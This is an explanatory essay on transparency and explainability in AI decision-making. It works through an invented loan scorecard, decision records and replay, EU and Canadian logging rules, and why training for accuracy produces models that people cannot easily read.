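# Transparency and explainability in AI decision-making, and why optimised black-box models resist audit

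## Tracing a decision and explaining it are two different tasks

Regulators, auditors and the public want transparency and explainability from computer systems that make decisions about people, such as those lenders use to grant or refuse credit and employers use to sort job applications. Someone checking a decision can ask for a trace of the data and logic that led from the input to the outcome, while the person affected usually wants a reason in ordinary words. People often use one name for both requests, but a lender can satisfy either one without satisfying the other.

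### A loan application that falls ten points short

At the core of any such system is a model, a calculation that turns facts about a case into an output such as a score. The facts that the calculation uses are its features. Model 1, a small invented example, scores loan applicants on three features, each of which is either 1 (yes) or 0 (no):

- J: two years or more in the current job
- D: debts below 30% of income
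- A: a bank account that the applicant has held for five years or more

Everyone starts with 40 points, and the features add the rest:

score = 40 + 40J + 30D + 20A

The lender approves at 100 points or more.

The numbers 40, 40, 30 and 20 are the model's parameters, which are set during training. A computer works through past cases with known outcomes, here old loans, and adjusts the parameters until the scores separate the loans that were repaid from those that weren't as well as possible. Model 1 has four parameters, while a large neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, can have billions.

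A model version is one fixed set of parameters and settings. If the lender retrains Model 1 and the job feature is now worth 35 points, or if a manager lowers the approval mark from 100 to 95, the lender is running a new version, even though the name stays the same.

In an audit, someone other than a system's maker checks the system against a stated standard. The standard might be a law against discrimination or the lender's own published rules. A company's tests of its own product can be valuable, but they are not an audit in this sense. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, describe a CV-screening model at Amazon that disadvantaged women; Amazon's own testing revealed the fault.

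Now suppose that someone applies who has low debts and an old bank account, but less than two years in the current job. J is 0, D is 1 and A is 1. The score comes to 90 and the lender refuses. Here are a trace of that refusal and an explanation of it, side by side:

| Trace | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 40 (everyone) + 0 (J = 0) + 30 (D = 1) + 20 (A = 1) = 90. Approval mark: 100. Outcome: refuse. | "We refused your application because your time in your current job was too short." |

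With the trace and the formula, an auditor can redo the sum for this applicant or any other, and can catch a clerk who typed J = 0 for somebody with three years in the job. The applicant may learn little from the trace, or may misread it. For example, the applicant may see that the bank account contributed only 20 points and think it is a weak spot, although 20 is the most an account can earn.

The plain sentence avoids that confusion and identifies what mattered. Nobody can score above 90 without the 40 points for the job, and this applicant would have scored 130 with them. But the sentence leaves out most of Model 1. A friend with three years in the job, heavy debts and a new account might hear about the letter, apply with some confidence, and be refused with 80 points. Neither account shows whether two years in a job is a sensible test of who repays.

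### What the two words mean, and how usage varies

In this example, transparency is the ability to trace the data and logic of a decision from input to outcome. Explainability is the ability to explain the decision afterwards in a way a non-technical person can understand. Alison Powell, of the London School of Economics, makes a similar distinction. In a project on automated decisions, Powell's team took transparency to mean "seeing the detail of how an automated system works". Explainability concerned the information people get about how the system reached a particular decision, and how good that information is.

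The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses three terms where Powell uses two. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework for managing the risks of AI, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the result means to the user. Under this scheme, the sentence in the applicant's letter belongs under interpretability, while the sum 40 + 0 + 30 + 20 belongs partly under transparency and partly under explainability. The scheme may change, because on 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework for public comment, called SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for super intelligence.

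The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) use the term "transparency" more broadly. Their joint *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) defines an AI system as transparent when stakeholders receive relevant information about it, such as its limitations, data and design choices. A lender could largely meet that definition with a good leaflet about Model 1 and still keep no record of any single decision.

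ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025) comes closer to the definition above. It defines explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Explainability therefore depends on the audience, since a trace that satisfies statisticians makes a system explainable to statisticians and perhaps to nobody else. The document acknowledges that the field's terminology is inconsistent and uses explainability as an umbrella term that includes legible models, meaning those whose full logic a trained person can read and check, as is easy with Model 1.

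The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, defines explanation very broadly. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* separates process-based explanations, which show that an organisation governed the design and use of its system properly, from outcome-based explanations, which account for one decision. To explain the reasons behind an outcome, the ICO asks for both a technical rationale (how the model's variables and rules turned the inputs into the output) and a translation of the system's workings into everyday language. It lists these as separate items, which in the loan example are the trace and the letter. A vendor who calls a product transparent may therefore mean that it comes with documentation or that it logs every decision, so it helps if buyers ask which.

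### Four combinations

Since tracing and explaining are separate tasks, an organisation can do both, neither, or only one of them.

| | The affected person gets a usable reason | The affected person gets no usable reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can trace the decision** | The lender publishes Model 1's formula, gives the applicant the recorded inputs, and writes that the time in the job was too short | The lender publishes the formula, and its letter contains only the sum and the total |
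| **Outsiders cannot trace the decision** | A drone insurer shows how a quote would change in other conditions, and keeps its pricing formula private | New York City assigns pupils to schools by a process that it does not disclose to families |

The insurance example comes from Powell's project. The team worked with Flock, a company that sold drone insurance by the flight and priced it on location, weather and the pilot's experience. With the design studio Projects by IF, the researchers built trial screens for Flock's customers, including one that showed how a quote might have changed under different conditions. A pilot who learns that a calmer day would have cost less can act on that without seeing the formula.

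Cofone and Strandburg describe a school-matching algorithm in New York that combines priority rules with random lottery numbers. School officials defend its secrecy by citing trade secrets and a worry that parents would game the system. A family whose child misses a preferred school cannot check the match or learn what would have changed it.

A system's place in the table depends on who is trying to trace the decision. The insurer's engineers can presumably trace a quote that the customer cannot, and an auditor with the right access might be able to trace it too.

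Scholars disagree about whether an explanation without transparency is worth having. Powell holds that automated decision-making must be transparent to be explainable. The sociologist Elena Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, argues that it does not. Esposito points out that people explain themselves to one another without disclosing how their neurons work. They reformulate what they did in terms that suit the listener, and the explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or ask for more. In Esposito's view, demanding to see the inner process only when the decision-maker is a machine would be a double standard. Esposito also cites the media scholar Taina Bucher's warning that too much information can get in the way of understanding, as it does for the applicant puzzling over those 20 points.

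The argument shows that people can understand an explanation without a trace, but not that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the decision. Esposito accepts that these explanations can differ from what the algorithm does. If the lender's letter had given a recent change of address as the reason for the decision, an applicant who moved last spring would have found that plausible, could have responded to it, and might even have put off the next move. Model 1 has no feature for addresses, so anyone with the trace would see the mistake at once, but the applicant, who has only the letter, would not. Powell's requirement therefore seems too strong as a condition for understanding an explanation, but about right as a condition for checking it.

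### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

A black box is a model whose logic a person cannot follow. In an influential 2016 article, Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of this opacity: the owner conceals how the model works, the onlooker lacks the technical training to read it, or the model is too complex for human reasoning. *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, discusses possible remedies for each. Disclosure, the remedy people propose most readily, works well only against concealment.

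Secrecy can make even a simple model a black box. Model 1 would become one if its owner kept the formula secret. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses criminal history and demographic data to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost describes it as a statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess if it weren't protected as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method when it considered the tool in *State v. Loomis*. It still let judges consult the scores, with written warnings attached, but barred them from treating a score as the deciding factor in a sentence.

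Owners usually defend secrecy by saying that competitors would copy the model or that applicants would game it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both can happen but think the risk of gaming is much narrower than owners claim. Disclosure invites serious gaming only if the model relies on imperfect proxies for what the decision-maker cares about, people can alter those proxies with little effort or expense, and doing so leaves their real eligibility unchanged. By that test, disclosing Model 1 would invite little gaming. Applicants can't make a bank account older, and a borrower who pays off debts has probably become a better risk. An applicant could still game the model by moving a debt into a relative's name for the week of the application.

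Sources disagree on how hard it is to lift secrecy. Philosophical Disquisitions rates it as the easiest of the three causes to address, since people created it and can undo it, while *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) presents it as a stubborn problem that some would rather not solve. Either way, the obstacles are interests and law, and removing them takes no new technique. A middle course is to let appointed auditors examine the model for the public, much as regulators examine medicines. The auditor can then trace the decision, but it stays opaque to the applicant.

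Disclosure is much less useful to people without technical training. If every organisation published its source code, most of the people affected could not read it. Burrell's suggestions included specialist journalists who translate for the public, and *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) adds better education in computing and independent experts to advise people affected by a decision. A model as small as Model 1 can be explained accurately in one sentence.

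Complexity is a harder problem because it affects experts too. Burrell, quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025), traced it to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". If a lender discloses every parameter of a large neural network, an expert with the applicant's data can recompute the score, as with Model 1, and see every step of the calculation. But the calculation now has millions of terms, and none of them need correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise as a reason.

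Reviewers can also struggle when there are too many models, even if each one is manageable. Rost gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Its staff could review any one of these devices, but reviewing all of them strains their capacity.

Proposed remedies for complexity differ. *The Tyranny of Data?* recommends replacing the model with one that people can read, which may be less accurate. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* would keep the model and equip the system to generate explanations of its decisions. The second approach can provide explainability but not transparency, because the logic that produced the score remains as hard to follow as before.

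Cofone and Strandburg add that complexity does not justify disclosing nothing. A lender that cannot explain how its network weighs a short job history can still publish what it trained the network to predict, which past loans it used, and how the network's known errors are distributed across groups of applicants.

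## What it takes to trace one decision from input to outcome

The sum 40 + 0 + 30 + 20 traces what Model 1 did with the applicant's features. The lender also had to find out when the applicant started the job, turn that date into J = 0, compare the total with the approval mark and send a letter. A decision record is everything stored about one decision that would let someone reconstruct it, so it has to cover those steps as well.

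Suppose that the lender uses a language model, a neural network that reads and writes text, to find the start date in a letter from the applicant's employer. The lender's software also searches the lending manual for relevant passages, such as the rule on people who change posts within one firm, and passes them to the language model with the letter. Model 1 then scores the applicant, and a loan officer checks the refusal before it goes out. A full record could look like this:

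| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Application received 20 May 2026, decided 5 June 2026 |
| Raw data | Income €30,000 a year (payslips); debts €6,000 (credit bureau); account opened 14 April 2015 (bank statement); employer's letter of 12 May 2026 (copy kept) |
| Language model | Developer, product and exact version; server software and type of chip |
| Prompt | "On what date did this person start the current job?" |
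| Retrieved documents | Employer's letter; section 4 of the lending manual, March 2026 edition (copy kept) |
| Settings | Temperature 0 |
| Language model's answer | 3 June 2024 |
| Features | J = 0, D = 1, A = 1; feature code version 7, which counts time up to the day of application |
| Scoring model | Model 1, version 1: 40 + 40J + 30D + 20A |
| Score | 90 |
| Threshold | 100 |
| Business rules | Applicant is an adult: passed. No bankruptcy in the past six years: passed |
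| Human step | Officer 31 opened the file at 10:02, viewed the employer's letter, confirmed the refusal at 10:09 |
| Notice | Letter sent 5 June 2026: "We refused your application because your time in your current job was too short." |

### What each entry is for

The raw data let an investigator check the features. This applicant reached two years in the job on 3 June, after applying but before the lender decided. If the feature code had counted up to the day of the decision, J would have been 1 and the score 130, and the lender would have approved the loan. Anyone who sees only J = 0 can't discover that the refusal depended on the choice of end date. The source of each item matters too, because a lender that finds a wrong debt figure needs to know who supplied it. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), lists nineteen kinds of information that a record can hold, including the source of the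 input data and the model's version and configuration.

If the language model had misread the date, the investigator would need the prompt and the retrieved documents to find out why. The employer's letter may have been ambiguous, or the search may have retrieved the wrong section of the manual. Since manuals change, the lender should keep a copy of the retrieved passage, not just a link to the current edition. It should also record the exact version of the language model, since the product name alone doesn't identify the version.

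The settings matter because they affect the text a language model produces. The model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. Temperature controls how random the pick is. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures it draws at random, so the record must also include the seed, the number that started the random draw.

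The score shows how far the applicant fell short, and without it an investigator can't tell whether a disputed decision went wrong in the scoring or in a later step. The threshold and the business rules are separate from the model, so keeping a copy of the model doesn't preserve them. A bankruptcy rule can turn a passing score of 130 into a refusal, which would look like a malfunction if nobody had recorded the rule.

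The human step is harder to record. The entry "Confirmed by officer 31" doesn't show whether the officer read the letter or clicked through forty refusals in a minute, though the times in the specimen record help a little. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, times and versions are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In AESIA's worked example about staff promotions, the employer also stores the assessors' comments and the justification for each decision.

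Finally, the lender should keep the exact wording of its letter. Otherwise nobody can later compare the reason it gave with the trace.

### Replay as the test of a record

Someone can test a record by replaying the decision, running the recorded inputs through the recorded model version to see whether the outcome is the same. The replay should start from the raw data, because a replay that starts from J = 0 will reproduce the 90 points even when J is wrong.

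A matching replay does not prove that the lender used Model 1. Suppose the lender had used a retrained version in which the job feature is worth 35 points. This applicant would still have scored 90, because J is 0, and a replay with Model 1 would have matched. An auditor could catch the substitution by replaying other cases. Someone with a long-held job, heavy debts and an old account scores 100 under Model 1 and is approved, but scores 95 under the retrained version, which is below the approval mark of 100. An undisclosed change of the approval mark from 100 to 95 would be harder to find. Nobody can score between 95 and 99 under Model 1, so replaying every outcome in the lender's files would not reveal it.

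### Why a replay can fail when nothing has changed

Model 1 adds whole numbers, so replaying the scoring step gives 90 every time. Replaying the language model may give a different result, even with the same version, prompt, documents and settings, because computers round the numbers they work with.

If a computer keeps only three digits of any number, its total for 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 depends on the order in which it adds them. From left to right, it gets 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and the second 0.004 is lost in the same way, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. Real computers keep many more digits but have the same problem. In the number format that most programming languages use by default, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 from left to right, and to 0.6 if the computer adds the last two numbers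 first.

A replay can fail if the order of addition changes between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the main cause in language models is a change in how many requests the server processes together, rather than the chips, which many engineers had blamed. A chip splits a calculation among many small processors that may finish in an unpredictable order, but the same multiplication, repeated on the same chip, gives the same result to the last digit. The server, however, handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up long sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. No information passes between users' requests, but the applicant's file could still get a slightly different calculation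 at midday than at midnight.

To see how much this matters, the lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large language model with public parameters, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, which is part of Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

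Such tiny rounding differences change the output only where two tokens are almost equally probable, but once one token changes, everything after it can change too. A short answer such as a start date would therefore probably be the same in most replays. If the language model wrote a page-long assessment of each applicant, the lender should expect the wording to vary between replays and the verdict to change occasionally.

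The lab also built a fix by rewriting the operations that contain long sums so that the order of addition stays the same whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the fix slows the software. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 after an improvement to one operation. Later the same month, LMSYS announced in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) that SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, now offered deterministic operation that built on the lab's work.

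So exact replay is possible, but only if whoever runs the server chooses it and accepts the slowdown. A different type of chip or software version can also change the result, which is why the specimen record lists both. A lender that rents its language model from another firm may control none of this. It can still store the model's answer, as the specimen record does with "3 June 2024", and then anyone can replay the rest of the decision exactly. To check the language model's step, an auditor can repeat the request many times and report how often the model returns the same date.

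### From training data to parameters

A replay can confirm that Model 1 gives this applicant 90 points, but it can't show why two years in a job are worth 40 of them. That number came from the old loans the lender used to train the model, so a full trace has a second, longer part, from the training data to the parameters.

Provenance records describe where data came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards, sometimes as a graph that links each dataset to those made from it. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 95 publications on the subject, with a focus on language models. They argue that provenance records can help distinguish between bias that a model took from its data and bias that arose in its design or training.

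For Model 1, such a record might show that the lender used 20,000 loans from 2015 to 2019, removed those without a job start date, and counted a loan as repaid if no payment was more than 90 days late. An auditor could then ask whether the lender had removed most self-employed borrowers, who often have no start date. If so, Model 1 learned very little about them, and the auditor would have found this weakness without looking at the model's parameters.

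It's much harder to say which old loans led to this refusal. Training sets the parameters from all the loans together, and as Hohensinner and colleagues point out, parameters carry no link back to the data. One could remove a single loan, retrain Model 1 and see what changes. With 20,000 loans, the points for the job feature might change from 40 to 39.99, and the applicant would still be refused. The same would probably hold for each of the other 19,999, so no single loan would count as the cause. Removing loans in groups would be more informative, but there are far too many possible groups to test them all.

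Large language models make the problem worse. FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training them, contains up to 15 trillion tokens, and nobody can retrain a large model for every document in it. Removing one web page also achieves little if a hundred others repeat it. Hohensinner and colleagues conclude that language models can't currently trace their output back to its original sources. They add that the largest developers keep their training data secret, and that people edit sources so that earlier versions disappear. Developers also increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and the sources behind that text are unknown too.

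### Evidence spread over several firms

So far the lender has held the whole record, but in practice several firms usually contribute to a system like this one. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish six roles in what they call AI supply chains: infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing firms and users. These firms often tell one another little about what they depend on.

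In the loan example, a credit bureau knows where the €6,000 debt figure came from. The developer of the language model knows which version ran on 5 June, and a cloud company knows how busy the server was. A software firm that sells the whole package to lenders holds the prompt and the feature code. The lender, which the applicant will contact, has the application, the record of the officer's actions and the letter.

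*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes this as a gap between legal duty and technical visibility. The organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. When companies connect an AI service to their own systems, they commonly log inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration, thresholds or later processing, which make up about half of the specimen record.

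Information also disappears when one firm passes on only a result. Model 1 distinguishes eight kinds of applicant and refuses five of them, with scores of 40, 60, 70, 80 and 90. If the software firm sends the lender only the word "refuse", the lender can't tell which of the five kinds the applicant is. Hopkins and colleagues identify this as a general obstacle, because nobody can reason back from an output to a single source when different inputs can lead to the same output. In longer chains, where one firm's output becomes another firm's input, information can be lost at every link.

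### What the law requires firms to keep

The EU AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to spot risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system after its sale and in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. A credit-scoring log might therefore satisfy Article 12 without containing enough detail to replay a decision.

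Article 19 requires providers, the firms that put a system on the market, to keep these logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out a matching duty for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial law keep the logs with the documents they already maintain under that law. Both duties cover only logs under the firm's own control, so neither obliges the lender to obtain logs that its suppliers hold.

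None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. A system already in service on the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A lender that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore stay outside the logging rules for years.

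The same regulation is meant to narrow the gap between firms. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and firms that breach this duty risk a fine. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. In the loan example, this should help the software firm get records from the language model's developer. The lender is not a party to that agreement and would have to secure access in its own contract.

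Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) makes the institution that uses a model responsible for having adequate documentation of it. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies. It applies to all types of models and prohibits none, according to OSFI's *Backgrounder*. Each institution's model inventory serves as the "system of record" for key information about its models. During the consultation, some respondents asked what would happen if a vendor refused to share enough documentation. OSFI made no exception and replied that each institution must ensure it gets adequate documentation. A bank that can't get it will presumably have to find another vendor. The inventory doesn't replace records of individual decisions, but it makes them more useful, because a version number in a decision record is of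 little help if nobody can find out what that version was.

### A complete trace that gives no reason

Even if every firm handed over its logs, the server ran in deterministic mode and the lender had stored every intermediate number, the language model's trace would be far longer than Model 1's, which has only four terms. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and Hohensinner and colleagues cite a 2025 model with a trillion. A model built like GPT-3 performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so someone checking GPT-3's multiplications at one a second would need about 5,500 years for a single token.

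At the end, this person would know that the computer had made no mistake and that the model's output was "3 June 2024", but not why the model produced that date rather than another one in the letter.

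## Why training for accuracy produces models that people cannot read

Training adjusts a language model's parameters to make its predictions more accurate, without regard to whether a person can interpret the result. The same is true of many models that score loans.

### What training minimises

Suppose that the lender has n old loans. For loan i, xᵢ stands for the borrower's features and yᵢ for the outcome, 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A model with parameters θ turns the features into a predicted chance of repayment, f(xᵢ; θ). Training is a search for the parameters that make the average penalty for wrong predictions as small as possible:

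minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ))

The loss is the penalty for one loan. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the chance the model gave to what happened. If the model put the chance of repayment at 90% and the borrower repaid, the penalty is about 0.11. If the borrower defaulted, it is about 2.30, because the model had given that outcome only a 10% chance. For a neural network, the computer usually starts from random parameters. It works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the average loss, moves all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

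The formula has no term for how easily a person can follow the model. Two models with the same average loss rank equally, even if one fits on an index card and the other has a billion parameters. If the larger one's loss is even slightly lower, it ranks higher. Developers often add a penalty for large parameters, which helps to stop a model from memorising accidents in the old data, but making a billion parameters smaller does not make them easier to read.

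A developer who wants a legible model therefore has to impose legibility. One way is to allow only legible types of model, such as scorecards. Another is to charge for size, as in a formula from the computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*:

minimise over f: (share of past cases that f gets wrong) + λ × size(f)

If size is measured as the number of rules in the model, λ is the extra error the developer would accept to have one fewer rule. With λ at 0.01 and the lender's 20,000 old loans, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects the model's predictions for at least 200 loans. With λ at 0, a rule that corrects one prediction is worth adding, and the model can grow until nobody can read it.

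### How much there is to read

A scorecard with 20 features has 21 numbers, one for each feature and one for the points everyone starts with. A loan officer could learn them in an afternoon.

Many lenders' models are built from decision trees instead. A tree consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether debts are below 30% of income, and the answers lead to an end point that holds a prediction. A tree of depth 8 has up to eight questions along each route, so it has up to 2⁸ = 256 end points. In a boosted-tree model, the computer trains hundreds of trees one after another, each to correct the errors that the earlier ones left, and adds up their outputs. Five hundred trees of depth 8 have up to 128,000 end points. An applicant reaches only 500 of these, one per tree, but an auditor can learn little from those 500 numbers about what would have happened to a slightly different applicant.

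*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) reports that current language models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters. At 500 numbers per printed page, the scorecard would take up a few lines, the trees' end points would fill 256 pages, and a trillion parameters would fill two billion pages.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a linear model, the type to which scorecards belong, can be too long for a person to understand if it has thousands of variables. A phone book is also long, but anyone can use it because each entry makes sense without the others. Most parameters of a complex model don't make sense on their own, for several reasons.

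### Interactions between features

Model 1 gives 40 points for two years in the job, whatever the other features are, so a reader can tell how much those two years add to the score without looking at anything else.

Suppose the old loans show that a steady job matters most for people with heavy debts. A more flexible model might give applicants with heavy debts 50 points for a steady job and everyone else only 20. This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on another. It could make the predictions more accurate, but a steady job would no longer be worth a fixed number of points. With 20 yes-or-no features, the value of the job could depend on the other 19, which have 524,288 possible combinations.

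Developers can keep a few interactions between features readable. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and a patient analyst could look at a chart for each. But a tree of depth 8 can make a prediction depend on eight features at once, and nobody can draw a useful chart of that. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that models that add up a separate contribution from each feature perform worse where interactions among many features dominate. Interactions raise a model's capacity, which is how many different patterns of answers it can fit, and high capacity also limits what an auditor can establish by testing the model from outside.

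### Features that stand in for one another

People who stay in one job for years also tend to keep their bank accounts. Take an extreme case in which J and A agree for every past borrower: everyone with a long-held job has an old account, and nobody else does. Three different scorecards then give every past borrower exactly the same score:

| Scorecard | J = 1, D = 0, A = 1 | J = 0, D = 1, A = 0 | The refused applicant: J = 0, D = 1, A = 1 |
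|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: 40 + 40J + 30D + 20A | 100 | 70 | 90, refuse |
| Job only: 40 + 60J + 30D | 100 | 70 | 70, refuse |
| Account only: 40 + 30D + 60A | 100 | 70 | 130, approve |

The training objective can't distinguish between these scorecards, because they make the same errors on the old loans. But they give different results for the applicant, who has a new job and an old account, a combination that never occurred in the data. In real data the two features would occasionally conflict, and a few hundred unusual borrowers would determine how many points each feature gets.

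In a model with hundreds of related features, training can spread the weight of a trait such as gender thinly across many proxies. For example, according to Rystrøm and colleagues, Amazon's CV-screening model learned from ten years of CVs and penalised those that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports. They describe these signals as weak and dependent on context, so an auditor would have found no single rule against women to remove.

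Stand-ins can also mislead people who study a model from outside. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, the reoffending tool, and accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations. That would still matter to a defendant, but it would call for a different remedy than direct use of race would.

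In images, the stand-in may be something no developer thought of as a feature. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that used the word "portable" printed in the image. The word identifies the type of X-ray machine and shows nothing about the patient's lungs.

### Superposition: many concepts in the same units

A neural network holds its intermediate results in units. Networks appear to store many more concepts than they have units by representing each concept, such as "this letter mentions a probation period", as a pattern across several units. Researchers call this superposition, and it makes a network harder to read than if each unit stood for one concept.

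Suppose, as a toy example, that a network has four units, each either on or off, and has to keep track of six concepts that an employer's letter might mention. Four units form six pairs, so each concept can have its own pair. Units 1 and 2 together mean a probation period, units 1 and 3 mean parental leave, and so on. Someone who sees only that unit 1 is on can't tell which concept is present, because unit 1 belongs to three of the six pairs.

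The scheme fails if two concepts occur together. The concepts assigned to units 1 and 2 and to units 3 and 4 together switch on all four units, but so do those assigned to units 1 and 3 and to units 2 and 4, so the two combinations look identical. If most letters mention only one of the six concepts, this mix-up is rare and reduces accuracy only slightly, while representing two extra concepts may improve predictions considerably. Training for low error therefore favours fitting six concepts into four units over giving each concept its own unit. The possible gain grows quickly with size, as 1,000 units form 499,500 pairs. Real networks use graded values rather than on and off, and their patterns may involve many units.

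This makes it unclear even which parts of the model a reader should study, because a single unit may respond to unrelated kinds of text and a concept has no single location in the network. Researchers are building tools that try to separate the overlapping patterns.

### Many models that are almost equally accurate

The three scorecards illustrate what the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001 called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. If ε is a small margin, such as half a percentage point of error, the Rashomon set is everything that comes that close to the best model:

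Rashomon set = all models f with error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε

The effect appeared early in credit scoring. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score. Hoadley found that every model with 27 to 36 characteristics performed the same on loans held back for testing.

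Models in the set can disagree about individuals, as Model 1 and the account-only scorecard do. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) observes that if one model denies a loan and an equally accurate one would approve it, the applicant may have grounds to question the decision. According to earlier research it cites, such disagreement is greatest for people near the cutoff for approval and disproportionately affects minority groups.

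Models can also produce the same outcome for different reasons. Model 1 and the job-only scorecard both refuse the applicant, but only Model 1 uses the old account, which counts in the applicant's favour. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this "decision-basis multiplicity".

Data can show that a model predicts well without showing that its reasons are the true ones. The reason in the lender's letter, a short time in the job, correctly describes what Model 1 did but is much less well supported as a claim about who repays loans. In the extreme case above, the account-only scorecard fit the old loans just as well, and under that scorecard the short time in the job would not have mattered.

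Making the model legible doesn't solve this problem. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained one family of legible models with several different algorithms and found that equally accurate models could contradict one another. Legibility does let people see the contradiction and argue about it.

A large Rashomon set also lets developers choose among many equally accurate models. They can look for one that discriminates less, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes, or for one that people can read. The same paper warns that listing the whole set is generally infeasible, although Rudin reports that researchers can now do it for some simple model types, including small decision trees.

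### The case that legibility need not cost accuracy

Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and legibility, which he called the Occam dilemma. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote. Many researchers still assume something similar. The best-known attack on that assumption is Rudin's 2018 paper, published in a journal the following year. Rudin called the necessary trade-off a myth, at least for data with meaningful features, and argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use legible models instead of explaining black boxes.

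In one example from criminal justice, Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a model that has three rules. An algorithm called CORELS, which minimises error plus a penalty for each rule, produced the smaller model from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. That model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. The two models had similar true and false positive rates, but COMPAS gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one error.

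Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin, like Rost, attributes its opacity to secrecy. The comparison is therefore better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. A tie also doesn't show that either model is accurate enough for bail decisions.

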